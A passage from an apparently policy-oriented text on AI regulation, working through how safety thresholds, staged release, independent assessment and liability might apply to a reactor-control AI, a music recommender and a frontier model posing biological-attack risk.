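| Liability | A backup, because of the cap | Ordinary negligence | Strict, but inadequate for the worst harms |

For the reactor controller, engineers can work out the permitted rate of dangerous mistakes from an existing limit on core damage. Suppose the regulator allows core damage once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the operator reserves 1% of this for accidents that the AI controller starts. Those accidents may then damage the core at most once in a million reactor-years. If a separate shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, the controller may make a dangerous mistake at most once in 1,000 reactor-years. Showing this directly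 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 reactor-years without a dangerous mistake. With a second, equally reliable shutdown system that fails independently, the controller could make one dangerous mistake a year, and three reactor-years without one would be enough.

For the music recommender, the burden of almost any of these remedies would outweigh the benefit, because the company already has a reason to keep its listeners happy. If researchers found that it slightly harmed millions of people, it would make sense to apply a rule above a certain number of users, as with the video feed.

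A frontier model needs several remedies at once. Suppose a public body decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack, and works out that the model must therefore not double an attacker's chance of success. A developer's new model starts in the strict class, with tight security and access only for vetted users. To release it more widely with weaker safeguards, the developer has to show that the model stays below that capability threshold. The regulator chooses an assessor, who tests the model with questions the developer has never seen. If the results are unclear, the model stays in the strict class. If the model causes harm despite these checks, the developer pays as much of the damages as it can.

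The developer would have much less control over the required level of safety under this system. That level would still depend heavily on the estimate of how often people attempt biological attacks. If the estimate were ten times higher, the model would be allowed to give each attacker only a tenth as much help. Developers can't supply that figure, but governments might be able to improve it with their own intelligence data.
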